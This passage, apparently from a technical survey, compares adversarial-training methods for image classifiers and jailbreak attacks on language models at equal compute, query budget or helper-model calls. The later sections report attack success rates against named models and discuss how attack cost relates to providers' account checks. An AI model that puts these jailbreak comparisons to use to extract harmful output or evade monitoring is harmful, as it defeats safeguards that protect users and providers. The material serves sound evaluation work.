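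ConSDL uses about 12 times as many training FLOPs as a standard SAE, but this count excludes the compute needed to collect the activations. GPT-2 small, another model in the study, has activations of the same width, and running its first nine layers takes roughly 130 million FLOPs per token. Adding that compute to both methods cuts the ratio to about 3 for the smallest dictionary and 6 for the largest.

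Harvesting matters less to the comparison when the dictionary monitors a model in use, because the model is already running and all of the dictionary's computation is extra. A full forward pass of GPT-2 small takes about 250 million FLOPs per token, including the output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. The smallest ConSDL dictionary would add about 1.3 times that amount, while a standard SAE of the same size would add about 2%. ConSDL is therefore easier to justify for a single investigation that must be reproducible than for constant monitoring, at least on models this small.

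Training a standard SAE and running the per-input search only afterwards, on the inputs that matter, uses less compute. Choi's group tested this on artificial data. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the search raised the correlation with the true feature strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with about 9,000 features, which had learned mostly wrong directions, the correlation stayed at 0.05. Extra compute during the search helps only if training has found roughly the right features.

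## Adversarial training compared by time, compute, model size and data

In adversarial training, the compute for each update depends mostly on the number of attack steps per input. One method can therefore use several times as much compute as another that trains for the same number of epochs, or passes over the training images.

### What the inner attack adds to a training step

Bartoldson and colleagues explain their ninefold figure by counting in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes three, because its backward pass is worth two forward passes. An attack step takes only two, because its backward pass computes gradients for the image but not the parameters, so ten attack steps take 20. The group trained with TRADES, which compares the model's outputs on the original and altered images. TRADES adds one forward pass to the attack, and its update takes two forward passes and a double-sized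 backward pass worth four. The total is 20 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

Without TRADES, training with an n-step attack takes 2n + 3 forward passes per update, which is 5 for one step, 17 for seven and 23 for ten. With the compute for 100 epochs of ten-step training, a single-step method could train for 460 epochs. Matching epochs favours the stronger attack, whereas matching FLOPs gives the single-step method many more updates. Matching training time can give a different comparison from either, because time also depends on whether the code skips unneeded gradients.

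Researchers can also equalize time by shortening the baseline's attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* took about as long per epoch as training with 2.8 attack steps. The paper therefore includes a three-step baseline as well as the usual 40-step one, which took 8.7 times as long as the new method. A win over the three-step baseline is evidence that the method is better at equal time, but little evidence that it can replace 40-step training.

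### Single-step, free and multi-step training

The best-known early comparison is in *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). "Free" adversarial training, published the year before, shows the network the same batch of images several times in a row. Each backward pass produces gradients for both the images and the parameters, so one pass improves both the attack and the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter's method instead starts from a random change to the images, takes one large attack step and then updates the network. This requires two backward passes per update, so each iteration takes about twice as much compute as an iteration of free training.

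The group trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Each attack could change a pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the same limit applies to all the CIFAR-10 results below. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The table shows what each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy. All three methods used the same fast training recipe. The arithmetic column is based on the counts above.

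| Method | Passes over the images | Updates, in epochs | Arithmetic, in forward passes per image | Seconds per epoch of updates | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 15 | 15 | 75 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, 8 repeats per batch | 10 | 80 | 240 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Seven-step | 10 | 10 | 170 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

Seven-step training needed the fewest updates, and single-step training needed the least arithmetic and time. Free training and seven-step training took the same time, although free training did about 40% more arithmetic. Both made 80 forward and backward passes per image, and the timings are consistent with a program that calculates every gradient on every pass. Code that skipped the unneeded gradients might have made seven-step training faster than free training.

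The ranking changed with more training time. Single-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes and free training 46.2% in 21 minutes, but seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. These results favor single-step training for a team with ten minutes and seven-step training for a team with an hour, unless single-step training would improve enough with the extra time to catch up.

The paper also compares its six minutes with more than 80 hours for the original seven-step code. Most of that difference comes from the fast recipe rather than the attack. The recipe, which uses a different network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, cut seven-step training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5. Switching to one attack step then made training another 2.8 times faster.

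On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, single-step training took 12.1 hours and free training took 52.2. Single-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy and free training 43.3% when pixels could change by up to 2, and 30.2% and 31.1% when they could change by up to 4. But the single-step runs started on smaller images and used lower-precision arithmetic. Lower precision alone would have cut the free method's time to 38.8 hours. When Wong's group gave the free method the remaining shortcuts too, its accuracy fell, so the same training setup did not suit both methods.

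### Sudden collapse

Single-step training can fail abruptly. Wong and colleagues found that starting the attack from the unaltered image, or taking too large a step, left networks with about 85% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under a multi-step attack. They named this *catastrophic overfitting*. When they stopped training as soon as accuracy under attack collapsed on a small batch, these runs reached only 39% and 40% accuracy under attack.

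Later in 2020, Li, Liu and colleagues tracked the collapse epoch by epoch in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* A network trained with single-step attacks had 44.4% robust accuracy after 20 epochs and 0% after 21. One trained with ten-step attacks declined slowly, from 47.4% at epoch 30 to 31.7% at epoch 200. To explain the sudden collapse, the group tested the single-step alterations on a separately trained network and found that their effect dropped to that of random noise at epoch 21. The first network had learned to make its own single-step attack ineffective, so from then on it was hardly training against attacks.

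These results make it doubtful that single-step training could benefit from the extra hour in the example above. The result of a comparison at equal epochs also depends on when the runs stop, since the two methods are close at epoch 20 and one of them is useless an epoch later. A fair comparison uses the same stopping rule for every method and counts the compute used for the checks.

Li's group then let the attack's starting point and step size learn during training, so that the attack would grow stronger along with the network. After 30 epochs on an 18-layer network, this method, APART, had 49.3% robust accuracy and took 29 seconds per epoch. A ten-step method, ATTA-10, had 49.0% and took 140 seconds per epoch. On a larger network, ATTA-10 led by 54.3% to 51.1%. The ranking at equal epochs therefore reversed with network size, although the gap on the smaller network is small enough to be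 chance. At equal time, APART could have trained for more than four times as many epochs as ATTA-10 on either network, but the group did not report such a run.

### Newer comparisons at equal epochs

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than 20 methods in one codebase and used each to train the same network for 100 epochs without extra data. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, on CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny-ImageNet. LIET, FGSM-PGI and GradAlign are newer single-step methods.

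| Method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes | Memory for Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 | 4.6 GB |
| Multi-step, plain | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 476 | 4.5 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 44 | 19.6% | 187 | 18.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 | 6.8 GB |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 | 4.6 GB |
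| Wong's single-step method | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 | 4.6 GB |

The version of the baseline matters more than most differences between methods. Averaging the network's weights over training improved multi-step training on CIFAR-10 by six points and took about 1% more time. Comparing a new method that uses averaged weights with a baseline that doesn't would greatly overstate the new method's advantage.

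The best single-step methods came within about half a point of multi-step training in well under half the time. LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the variation between runs, and Pan and Yao helped develop LIET. The benchmark trains every method for the same number of epochs, so it doesn't show how well multi-step training would do in the 43 minutes LIET took, which is enough for about 37 epochs. Multi-step training might lose little accuracy, because Wong's group got 50.7% from seven-step training in roughly 40 epochs, though against a different attack.

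The methods rank differently by memory. FGSM-PGI nearly matches LIET on accuracy and time but needs four times the memory on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign was slower than multi-step training on Tiny-ImageNet, even though it takes only one attack step. Wong's method was unstable on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, so its small deficit to free training on that dataset is weak evidence that free training is better. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wong's method beat free training by almost three points in about the same time.

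Tuning can narrow the gaps between single-step methods. *SORA* (2026) presents a single-step method that works across datasets with fixed settings, and reports that some rivals come close when tuned separately for each dataset. Improvements designed for fast training can also help the slower baseline. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, softer labels and a TRADES-style loss improved both one-step and 20-step training and narrowed the gap between them.

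### Larger models or more images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much robustness improves with extra compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with 36 to 266 million parameters and one to ten attack steps, some with a million extra synthetic images. Among the best networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as FLOPs to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. Accuracy rose faster with compute among the networks trained on synthetic images.

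This study used either a million synthetic images or none, so extra compute could go toward a larger network, a stronger attack or more passes over the same images, but not toward more distinct images. The group also got 59.9% when it tried to reproduce a published result of 63.6% with the same settings, so the study's curve may be too low.

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data as well. They trained eight networks, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from seven generators. Four generators supplied datasets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and the other three stopped at 30 million. Almost every network saw each image once. The group measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for better images. It then fitted this law for the loss L, a measure of error on ordinary and attacked images:

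L = A/N^0.24 + B(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + E(1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, with A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second as D grows. The third term is a floor that more parameters or images can't lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

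The group also found that training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs. The rule for language models gives 6ND, and adversarial training takes nine times as much compute, which raises that to 54ND. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from these networks applying each parameter at many positions in an image.

At the time of the study, the strongest earlier entry of this network type had 267 million parameters and was trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. With the same compute, a network of 79 million parameters can train on about 338 million images. The table uses the published constants and assumes images of the same quality as the best generator's (FID 1.65).

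| | 267M parameters, 100M images | 79M parameters, 100M images | 79M parameters, 338M images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network term | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted loss | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

The law predicts that the larger network wins with equal data and the smaller one wins with equal compute. The predicted margin at equal compute is only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and depends on rounded constants. The law was also fitted without networks under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

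The smaller network trained by Bartoldson's group reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, and needs about 70% fewer FLOPs to run. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the split between parameters and data, because the smaller network trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images from three generators, and the earlier one on 50 million from a single generator.

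The best split of compute between network size and data also depends on the quality of the generated images. With good images, as compute increases, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. With the worst generator, most of the extra compute should go to a larger network.

More compute also helped. A network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images counting repeats, reached 73.71%. By the group's formula, it used about seven times the earlier network's compute to gain three points. The law predicts a ceiling near 90%, and the group estimated that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The 2024 study found a better way to divide compute but, like the 2023 study, concluded that compute alone is an impractical route to full robustness.

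### Synthetic data as a budget

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the 70.69% network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They also tested synthetic data more cleanly, keeping the network and number of updates fixed and changing only the number of generated images available for training.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
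|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

At equal training compute, the first million generated images raised robust accuracy by nine points, and the next 49 million raised it by about one more. The later images became more useful with longer training. Whether longer training helped depended on the amount of data. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

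The benefits of other training choices also depend on the amount of data. Stopping early gained nine points without synthetic images but nothing with a million. An earlier study without extra data found that a batch size of 128 worked best in the range from 64 to 512. With 5 million generated images, Wang and colleagues got 63.9% at 128 and 65.5% at 2,048. IDBH, a way of distorting training images, had led its rivals without extra data. With a million generated images, it scored 63.2%, against 63.4% for ordinary cropping and flipping. That difference is within the usual variation between runs, so the evidence shows that IDBH lost its lead but not that it fell behind.

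None of these comparisons includes the compute used to generate the images. Wang's group generated 5 million images to get their million, keeping those that another classifier scored highest. Debenedetti and colleagues left generation out deliberately, arguing that it takes little compute compared with training and that many runs can share the images. Bartoldson's count covers only the training loop.

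How much compute image generation adds, relative to training, depends on how often training reuses each image. Suppose a generator makes 20 passes per image, each using as much compute as a forward pass of the classifier being trained. Generating a million images and reusing them to supply 20 million training examples would then add less than 4% to the compute of ten-step TRADES training. For the smaller, 79-million-parameter network, generating 300 million images would add about 65%. If each of the earlier network's 50 million images took the same compute to generate, the smaller network's total compute would be about 50% higher than the earlier network's. Its win at equal training compute would then not be a win at equal total compute, unless the images already existed or other projects shared them.

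### RobustBench and certified training

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks networks by robust accuracy and has no column for training compute or time. Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and Bartoldson's network still ranks first, at 73.71%. On the harder CIFAR-100, Wang's 2023 network still ranks first, at 42.66%.

The CIFAR-10 table has an "extra data" column, but it marks networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images as having none. The synthetic images are mentioned only in the notes under each entry, though they can affect scores more than network size does. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images scores 58.5%, while two 70-layer networks trained without any extra data score 57.1% and 57.6%. Pan and Yao warn that huge synthetic datasets may contain images very close to the test images, which would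 inflate the scores.

Fast methods rank near the bottom. Wong's single-step network scores 43.2%, compared with 41.5% for free training and 44.0% for the original multi-step method, both of which used larger networks. Someone with a small budget could wrongly conclude from the ranking that single-step training is obsolete.

Users who care most about the compute needed to run a model need a comparison that matches inference compute. *GRAPE* (2026) compares a network that grows during training with a fixed one at equal or nearly equal FLOPs per image at inference, and reports parameter counts separately.

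*Certified training* aims to produce networks that a program can prove robust. One such network on RobustBench, a five-layer model from 2020, classifies 44.7% of ordinary images correctly, and a program has proved that it classifies 32.2% of test images correctly under any permitted change. Comparing that 32.2% with 73.71% under AutoAttack means comparing networks that differ greatly in size, data and compute, and a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than surviving an attack.

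Wong's group ran a more even test, using the same small network on MNIST for both methods and an exact solver to check robustness. The solver proved 96.8% robust accuracy for single-step training and 96.7% for 40-step training, although each 40-step update takes about 17 times the arithmetic. Both networks had trained against larger image changes than the solver checked. Exact proofs took too long for changes of the full training size, so the group had to rely on attacks, which gave robust accuracies of 88.8% for single-step training and 89.9% for 40-step training. Comparisons of certified methods at equal compute should therefore count the compute for proofs as well as for training.

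### Language models

The same trade-offs appear in language models. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared four defences for models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. R2D2 trains on adversarial text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead alters the model's internal activations, which are easier to search than text. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the numbers that represent each input token, and updates under 1% of the parameters. The paper's own method trains a tiny add-on to the activations and searches for alterations on a trimmed copy of the model. The success rates below are for an attack that adds a misleading string of tokens to the review.

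| Method | Parameters trained, Llama 8B | Trillion FLOPs per step, Llama 8B | ASR, Llama 8B | Trillion FLOPs per step, Pythia 1.4B | ASR, Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 100% | 3,750 | 58% | 162 | 19% |
| LAT | 100% | 167 | 2% | 28.6 | 14% |
| CAT | 0.56% | 185 | 8% | 32.2 | 19% |
| He's method | 0.007% | 140 | 15% | 19.6 | 33% |

CAT trains far fewer parameters than LAT but uses more FLOPs, so which is more efficient depends on the resource being compared. He's method trains the fewest parameters and uses the fewest FLOPs, but it gives weaker protection than LAT. Its largest saving over LAT is in memory, at 57 to 74%, while it takes 13 to 32% less time per step. It therefore makes most sense for a team whose hardware doesn't have enough memory to run LAT.

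These figures do not compare the methods at equal total compute or equal total time. On Pythia, the method from He and colleagues could take 46% more steps than LAT for the same FLOPs, but they did not test whether the extra steps would close the 19-point gap. They note, however, that R2D2 might improve with more training.

Trimming the copy of the model used to search for alterations saves compute, but trimming too much makes the training less effective. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the MLP layers of Pythia's copy cut the FLOPs per training step by 20% and raised attack success against the finished model from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised attack success to 89%, because alterations found on the copy no longer worked well on the full model.

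## Attacks compared by queries, compute and helper-model calls

An adversarially trained network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. An attack that runs out of budget too early makes the network look more robust than it is, so researchers who compare defences also need to compare the attacks.

### Image classifiers under a cap on passes

In 2024, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Each implementation could make up to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. An attack that makes one pass of each kind per iteration can therefore run for 1,000 iterations, a common setting in earlier papers.

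The number of passes per iteration can vary even between versions of the same attack. The ART library's version of the EAD attack made 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, or about five backward for each forward. The Foolbox library's version made 923 of each. At those rates, 1,000 iterations would take about 6,000 passes in ART and 2,000 in Foolbox. Other attacks use extra passes to restart or to search for good settings.

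For each image, the group recorded the smallest change that any implementation used to fool the classifier. An attack scores 100% if it always finds a change that small, and less if it needs larger changes or fails.

The same attack could rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on the implementation. In one CIFAR-10 test, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in ART. ART's version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it reached the cap before it tried smaller changes. In an ImageNet test, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original version. The two versions used different loss functions, so a larger cap might not have closed that gap. When a new attack beats APGD, the reason may be that APGD was poorly implemented.

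A cap limits how many passes an attack can make, but some attacks stop well short of it. In the CIFAR-10 test that counted how many pixels an attack changed, VFGA scored 80.2% with about 400 passes and FMN scored 85.3% with 2,000. FMN is the better choice for someone who can run 2,000 passes, but it might lose if both attacks had only 400. Cinà's group tested only one cap, so we can't tell from its results how the rankings would change with a different one.

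Attacks that make the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's PGD made almost the same number of passes on CIFAR-10, but in batches of 128 images, BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. On single images, they took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap on batches is probably because AdvLib was the only library that let such attacks use a different size limit for each image in a batch.

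### How many tries a score includes

For language models, researchers usually count the responses that an attack gets from the *target*, the model under attack. Many studies count a request as a success if at least one response is harmful, so the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of tries. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

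*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comparison published in 2023 scored methods on unequal numbers of responses. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while the attack GCG scored 31% using one response.

Chouldechova's group also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, 50 times each, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, the best scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of which did better. But an attack that needs 50 tries should at least beat sending the plain request 50 times.

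Allowing two attacks the same number of responses per request can change which one scores higher. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the small model Vicuna 7B with 50 requests. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and an attack called rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%.

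The group had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the smaller number of responses may explain only part of its fall. Neither attack had repeat runs. The second comparison was still not fully equal, because rewriting also used Vicuna to revise its prompts and check for refusals, and those uses did not count towards the limit of five.

### A shared cap on calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) sets a stricter rule. Every response from the target counts as one call, including refusals and responses from a warm-up phase. The attack stops at its first success or when it reaches the cap.

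The group compared 11 attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and a separate model, Llama Guard 4, judged the responses.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests at five calls, compared with 43.5% for another attack, BoN. At 100 calls, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead is the more certain of the two because it amounts to 34 requests, while BoN's later lead amounts to only nine. BoN also finished ahead on JailbreakBench, by 95% to 90%.

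The table shows the success rates of five of the attacks on JailbreakBench, averaged over the five target models.

| Cap on target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | BoN | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

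ReNeLLM leads at every cap, but the order below it changes. PAIR starts behind BoN and Rainbow Teaming, is ahead of both at five calls, and is behind both again at 30. If a paper reported only one row, its conclusion about PAIR could depend on which row it chose.

BoN's late lead in these averages doesn't hold against every target model. On HarmBench with 100 calls, BoN beat TAP by 71.0% to 22.5% against the larger gpt-oss model, but TAP beat BoN by 85.0% to 54.5% against GPT-4o.

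ReNeLLM's lead may also depend on the targets and the judge. The group ran some of the attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4o as the judge, and counted only its highest rating as a success. After 20 calls, ReNeLLM averaged 35.3%, TAP 35.0% and BoN 7.0%. Both the targets and the judge had changed, so it's unclear which change removed ReNeLLM's lead.

A larger cap also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently. Over 100 calls, it would record at least one false success for 63% of requests. This would help attacks that keep making calls, such as BoN, more than attacks that finish early.

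He and colleagues recalculated the curves for two of the targets on 2,000 random resamples of the HarmBench requests to test how much the results depend on the choice of requests. The overall shapes of the curves stayed the same, although some attacks were too close to separate at particular caps. The resamples reused the same responses and verdicts, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the group ran the attacks again.

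### Calls to helper models

Many attacks call a second model, or helper, while preparing their prompts. He and colleagues recorded these calls separately. The table shows how many helper calls each of four attacks needed to reach two success rates against Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Target-call cap for 60% success | Average helper calls | Target-call cap for 90% success | Average helper calls |
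|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

To reach 60%, ReNeLLM needs the fewest target calls but more than twice as many helper calls as PAIR. The count leaves out ReNeLLM's calls to a third model that filters its prompts.

Whether PAIR or ReNeLLM costs less depends on how much a target call costs relative to a helper call. PAIR makes about one helper call for each target call, so under its cap of 13 it probably averaged about seven target calls. ReNeLLM makes about six fewer target calls than PAIR but about ten more helper calls. Ignoring the filter, ReNeLLM therefore costs less if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a helper call. That is likely when the target is a large commercial model and the helper has 7 billion parameters, as it did here,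 but not when the two models are about the same size.

ReNeLLM no longer needed more helper calls than PAIR when tested against Llama 3.1 70B with a different helper and the HarmBench requests. To reach 60% success, both made 3.8 helper calls, but ReNeLLM needed one target call while PAIR needed a cap of seven. The target, helper and requests all differed from the first test, so it isn't clear which of these changes mattered.

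Some attacks, including BoN and CodeAttack, use no helper model. CodeAttack averaged 90.7% on HarmBench after trying all eight of its fixed prompts, compared with 81.3% for BoN and 70.3% for TAP after 100 calls. Neither the query count nor the helper-call count includes the work of writing those eight prompts, which He and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots attack success rate against average tokens per query for many attacks. PAIR is among the attacks with high success and heavy token use, while ReNeLLM has competitive success with far fewer tokens. To work out an attack's total token use, readers also need to know how many queries it makes.

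### Compute to 50% risk

FLOPs can put all these kinds of work on one scale. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues used them to compare GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack based on ready-made templates. Using the usual forward-pass formula, they added up the FLOPs for these parts of each query:

- JailBroken: the target's response and a judge's verdict
- PAIR: the same, plus a call to a helper with 7 billion parameters
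- GCG: the same as JailBroken, plus the equivalent of 131 forward passes through the target on a text of about 100 tokens

The group's main measure is *compute to 50% risk*, the average compute per request at the smallest query limit for which the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. The limits were 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 queries, so an attack that reaches 50% at its fifth query gets the average compute for a limit of six.

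Each cell in the table gives the HarmBench success rate at ten queries, then the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of FLOPs. SFT, DPO and RLVR are successive training stages after the base model.

| Target | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% / 9.2 | 100% / 11.2 | 100% / 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 50% / 52.4 | 42% / never | 31% / never |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 67% / 40.9 | 75% / 79.9 | 52% / 521.2 |
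| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 90% / 25.7 | 79% / 72.4 | 54% / 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% / 8.2 | 99% / 15.5 | 99% / 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% / 13.4 | 97% / 33.9 | 81% / 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% / 22.8 | 97% / 38.9 | 73% / 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% / 21.2 | 98% / 31.3 | 36% / never |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 83% / 24.5 | 75% / 44.8 | 67% / 189.0 |

At ten queries, PAIR beats JailBroken against Tulu 3 DPO, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. But PAIR needs more compute than JailBroken to reach 50% success on each model in the table, and it never reaches 50% against Tulu 3 SFT. In repeat tests on JailbreakBench, PAIR again needed more compute against every model. Its lead at ten queries stayed clear against Qwen3 4B but shrank to one point against Tulu 3 DPO and Qwen2.5 7B.

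The compute figures are for reaching a 50% success rate, and the order could differ at a higher rate. Against Tulu 3 DPO, PAIR reached 75% within ten queries, while JailBroken reached 67%. With as much compute as PAIR used, JailBroken could have made more queries and might have passed 75%, but the group stopped both attacks at ten.

Ehghaghi's group reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge read about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 trillion FLOPs. Several compute totals in the table are smaller than that, so the reported token count or the reported totals must be wrong.

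The judge must account for at least 60% of JailBroken's compute against Qwen2.5 0.5B. The total is 8.2 trillion FLOPs, and generating ten responses of 320 tokens with that model would take about 3.2 trillion.

Leaving out the judge would not make PAIR use less compute than JailBroken. PAIR does more work per query, so it could use less compute only by making fewer queries. Counting the judge adds compute to every query, which favours an attack that makes fewer queries, but PAIR used more compute even with the judge counted.

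The judge's compute matters more when researchers compare targets of different sizes. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. The group concludes that larger models are little better protected against low-compute attacks. JailBroken's success rate supports this, falling only from 99% to 94%. But the 2.8-fold figure understates the growth in the target's own compute, because the judge adds the same amount to every query regardless of the target's size.

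### Whether to match FLOPs or calls

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for comparing attacks by FLOPs because an attack may use gradients, helper models and judges as well as the target model, and these can only be added up in a common unit. They add that FLOPs can be converted into energy, time or money with a suitable factor, so rankings by FLOPs should carry over to those measures.

That last step requires the same conversion factor for every part of an attack. An attacker might run a helper on a home computer and pay a company for each call to the target, so the price of a FLOP would differ between the two. Converting each part at its own price could then produce a different ranking than converting the total at a single price.

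He and colleagues object that a FLOP total combines resources that are limited in different ways. Providers restrict how often an account can call a model, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or suspension. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may face very different numbers of these checks. Outsiders can also count calls to most commercial models, but not the FLOPs used.

A count of target calls leaves out computation done on other models. Ehghaghi's group, for example, used Qwen2.5 0.5B to prepare GCG's prompts and then tried them on Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests. A FLOP total includes that preparation but doesn't reflect the risk of detection. A provider is far more likely to notice a thousand calls than a few, yet a thousand calls to a small target can take fewer FLOPs than a few calls to a large one.

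Studies that compare attacks by FLOPs don't always agree. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured total FLOPs and required every attack to pass a filter that rejects unnatural text. An optimisation-based attack called PRS had the best success rate for its compute, averaging 82% over ten models, while PAIR averaged 13%. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves of success against FLOPs for four types of attack. They found that prompting attacks, which include PAIR, tended to use compute more efficiently than optimisation-based ones.

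The table from Ehghaghi's group is consistent with Wang's result, since PAIR used less compute than GCG wherever both reached 50%. But the table did not include PRS, and GCG averaged only 24% in Boreiko's tests. The groups may disagree largely because they chose different optimisation-based attacks. Matching FLOPs can't show which type of attack is better if each type includes both strong and weak attacks.

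### Ranking defended models

Which model looks safer also depends on whether attacks are compared by queries or FLOPs. With ten queries, JailBroken succeeds 86% of the time against Qwen3 4B and 90% against Tulu 3 RLVR, so Qwen3 4B looks slightly safer. But JailBroken needs less compute to reach 50% risk on Qwen3 4B (21.2 trillion FLOPs) than on Tulu 3 RLVR (25.7 trillion), which makes Qwen3 4B look less safe. The ranking also reverses in this way on JailbreakBench, though the compute figures there are too close to be sure.

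Qwen3 4B's lower compute figure may reflect its smaller size rather than weaker resistance to attacks. It has half as many parameters as Tulu 3 RLVR, so each response takes about half the compute. If attacks on two models succeed after the same number of queries, the attack on the larger model will use more FLOPs. When a model's weights are public, this difference affects what attackers pay, because they run the model themselves. When a company hosts the model, attackers pay the listed price instead, so the target's FLOPs are a poor measure of their costs.

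A company that hosts a model would do better to compare defences by how often attacks succeed within the number of calls an attacker could make before the company's checks stop the account. If those checks usually stop an account after about ten harmful requests, success at ten calls matters more than success at 100. When an attack nearly always succeeds eventually, the average number of calls it needs is also useful. ReNeLLM eventually succeeded on 99.0% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 97.0% against the larger gpt-oss, but it needed an average of 2.5 calls against Llama and 7.1 against gpt-oss.

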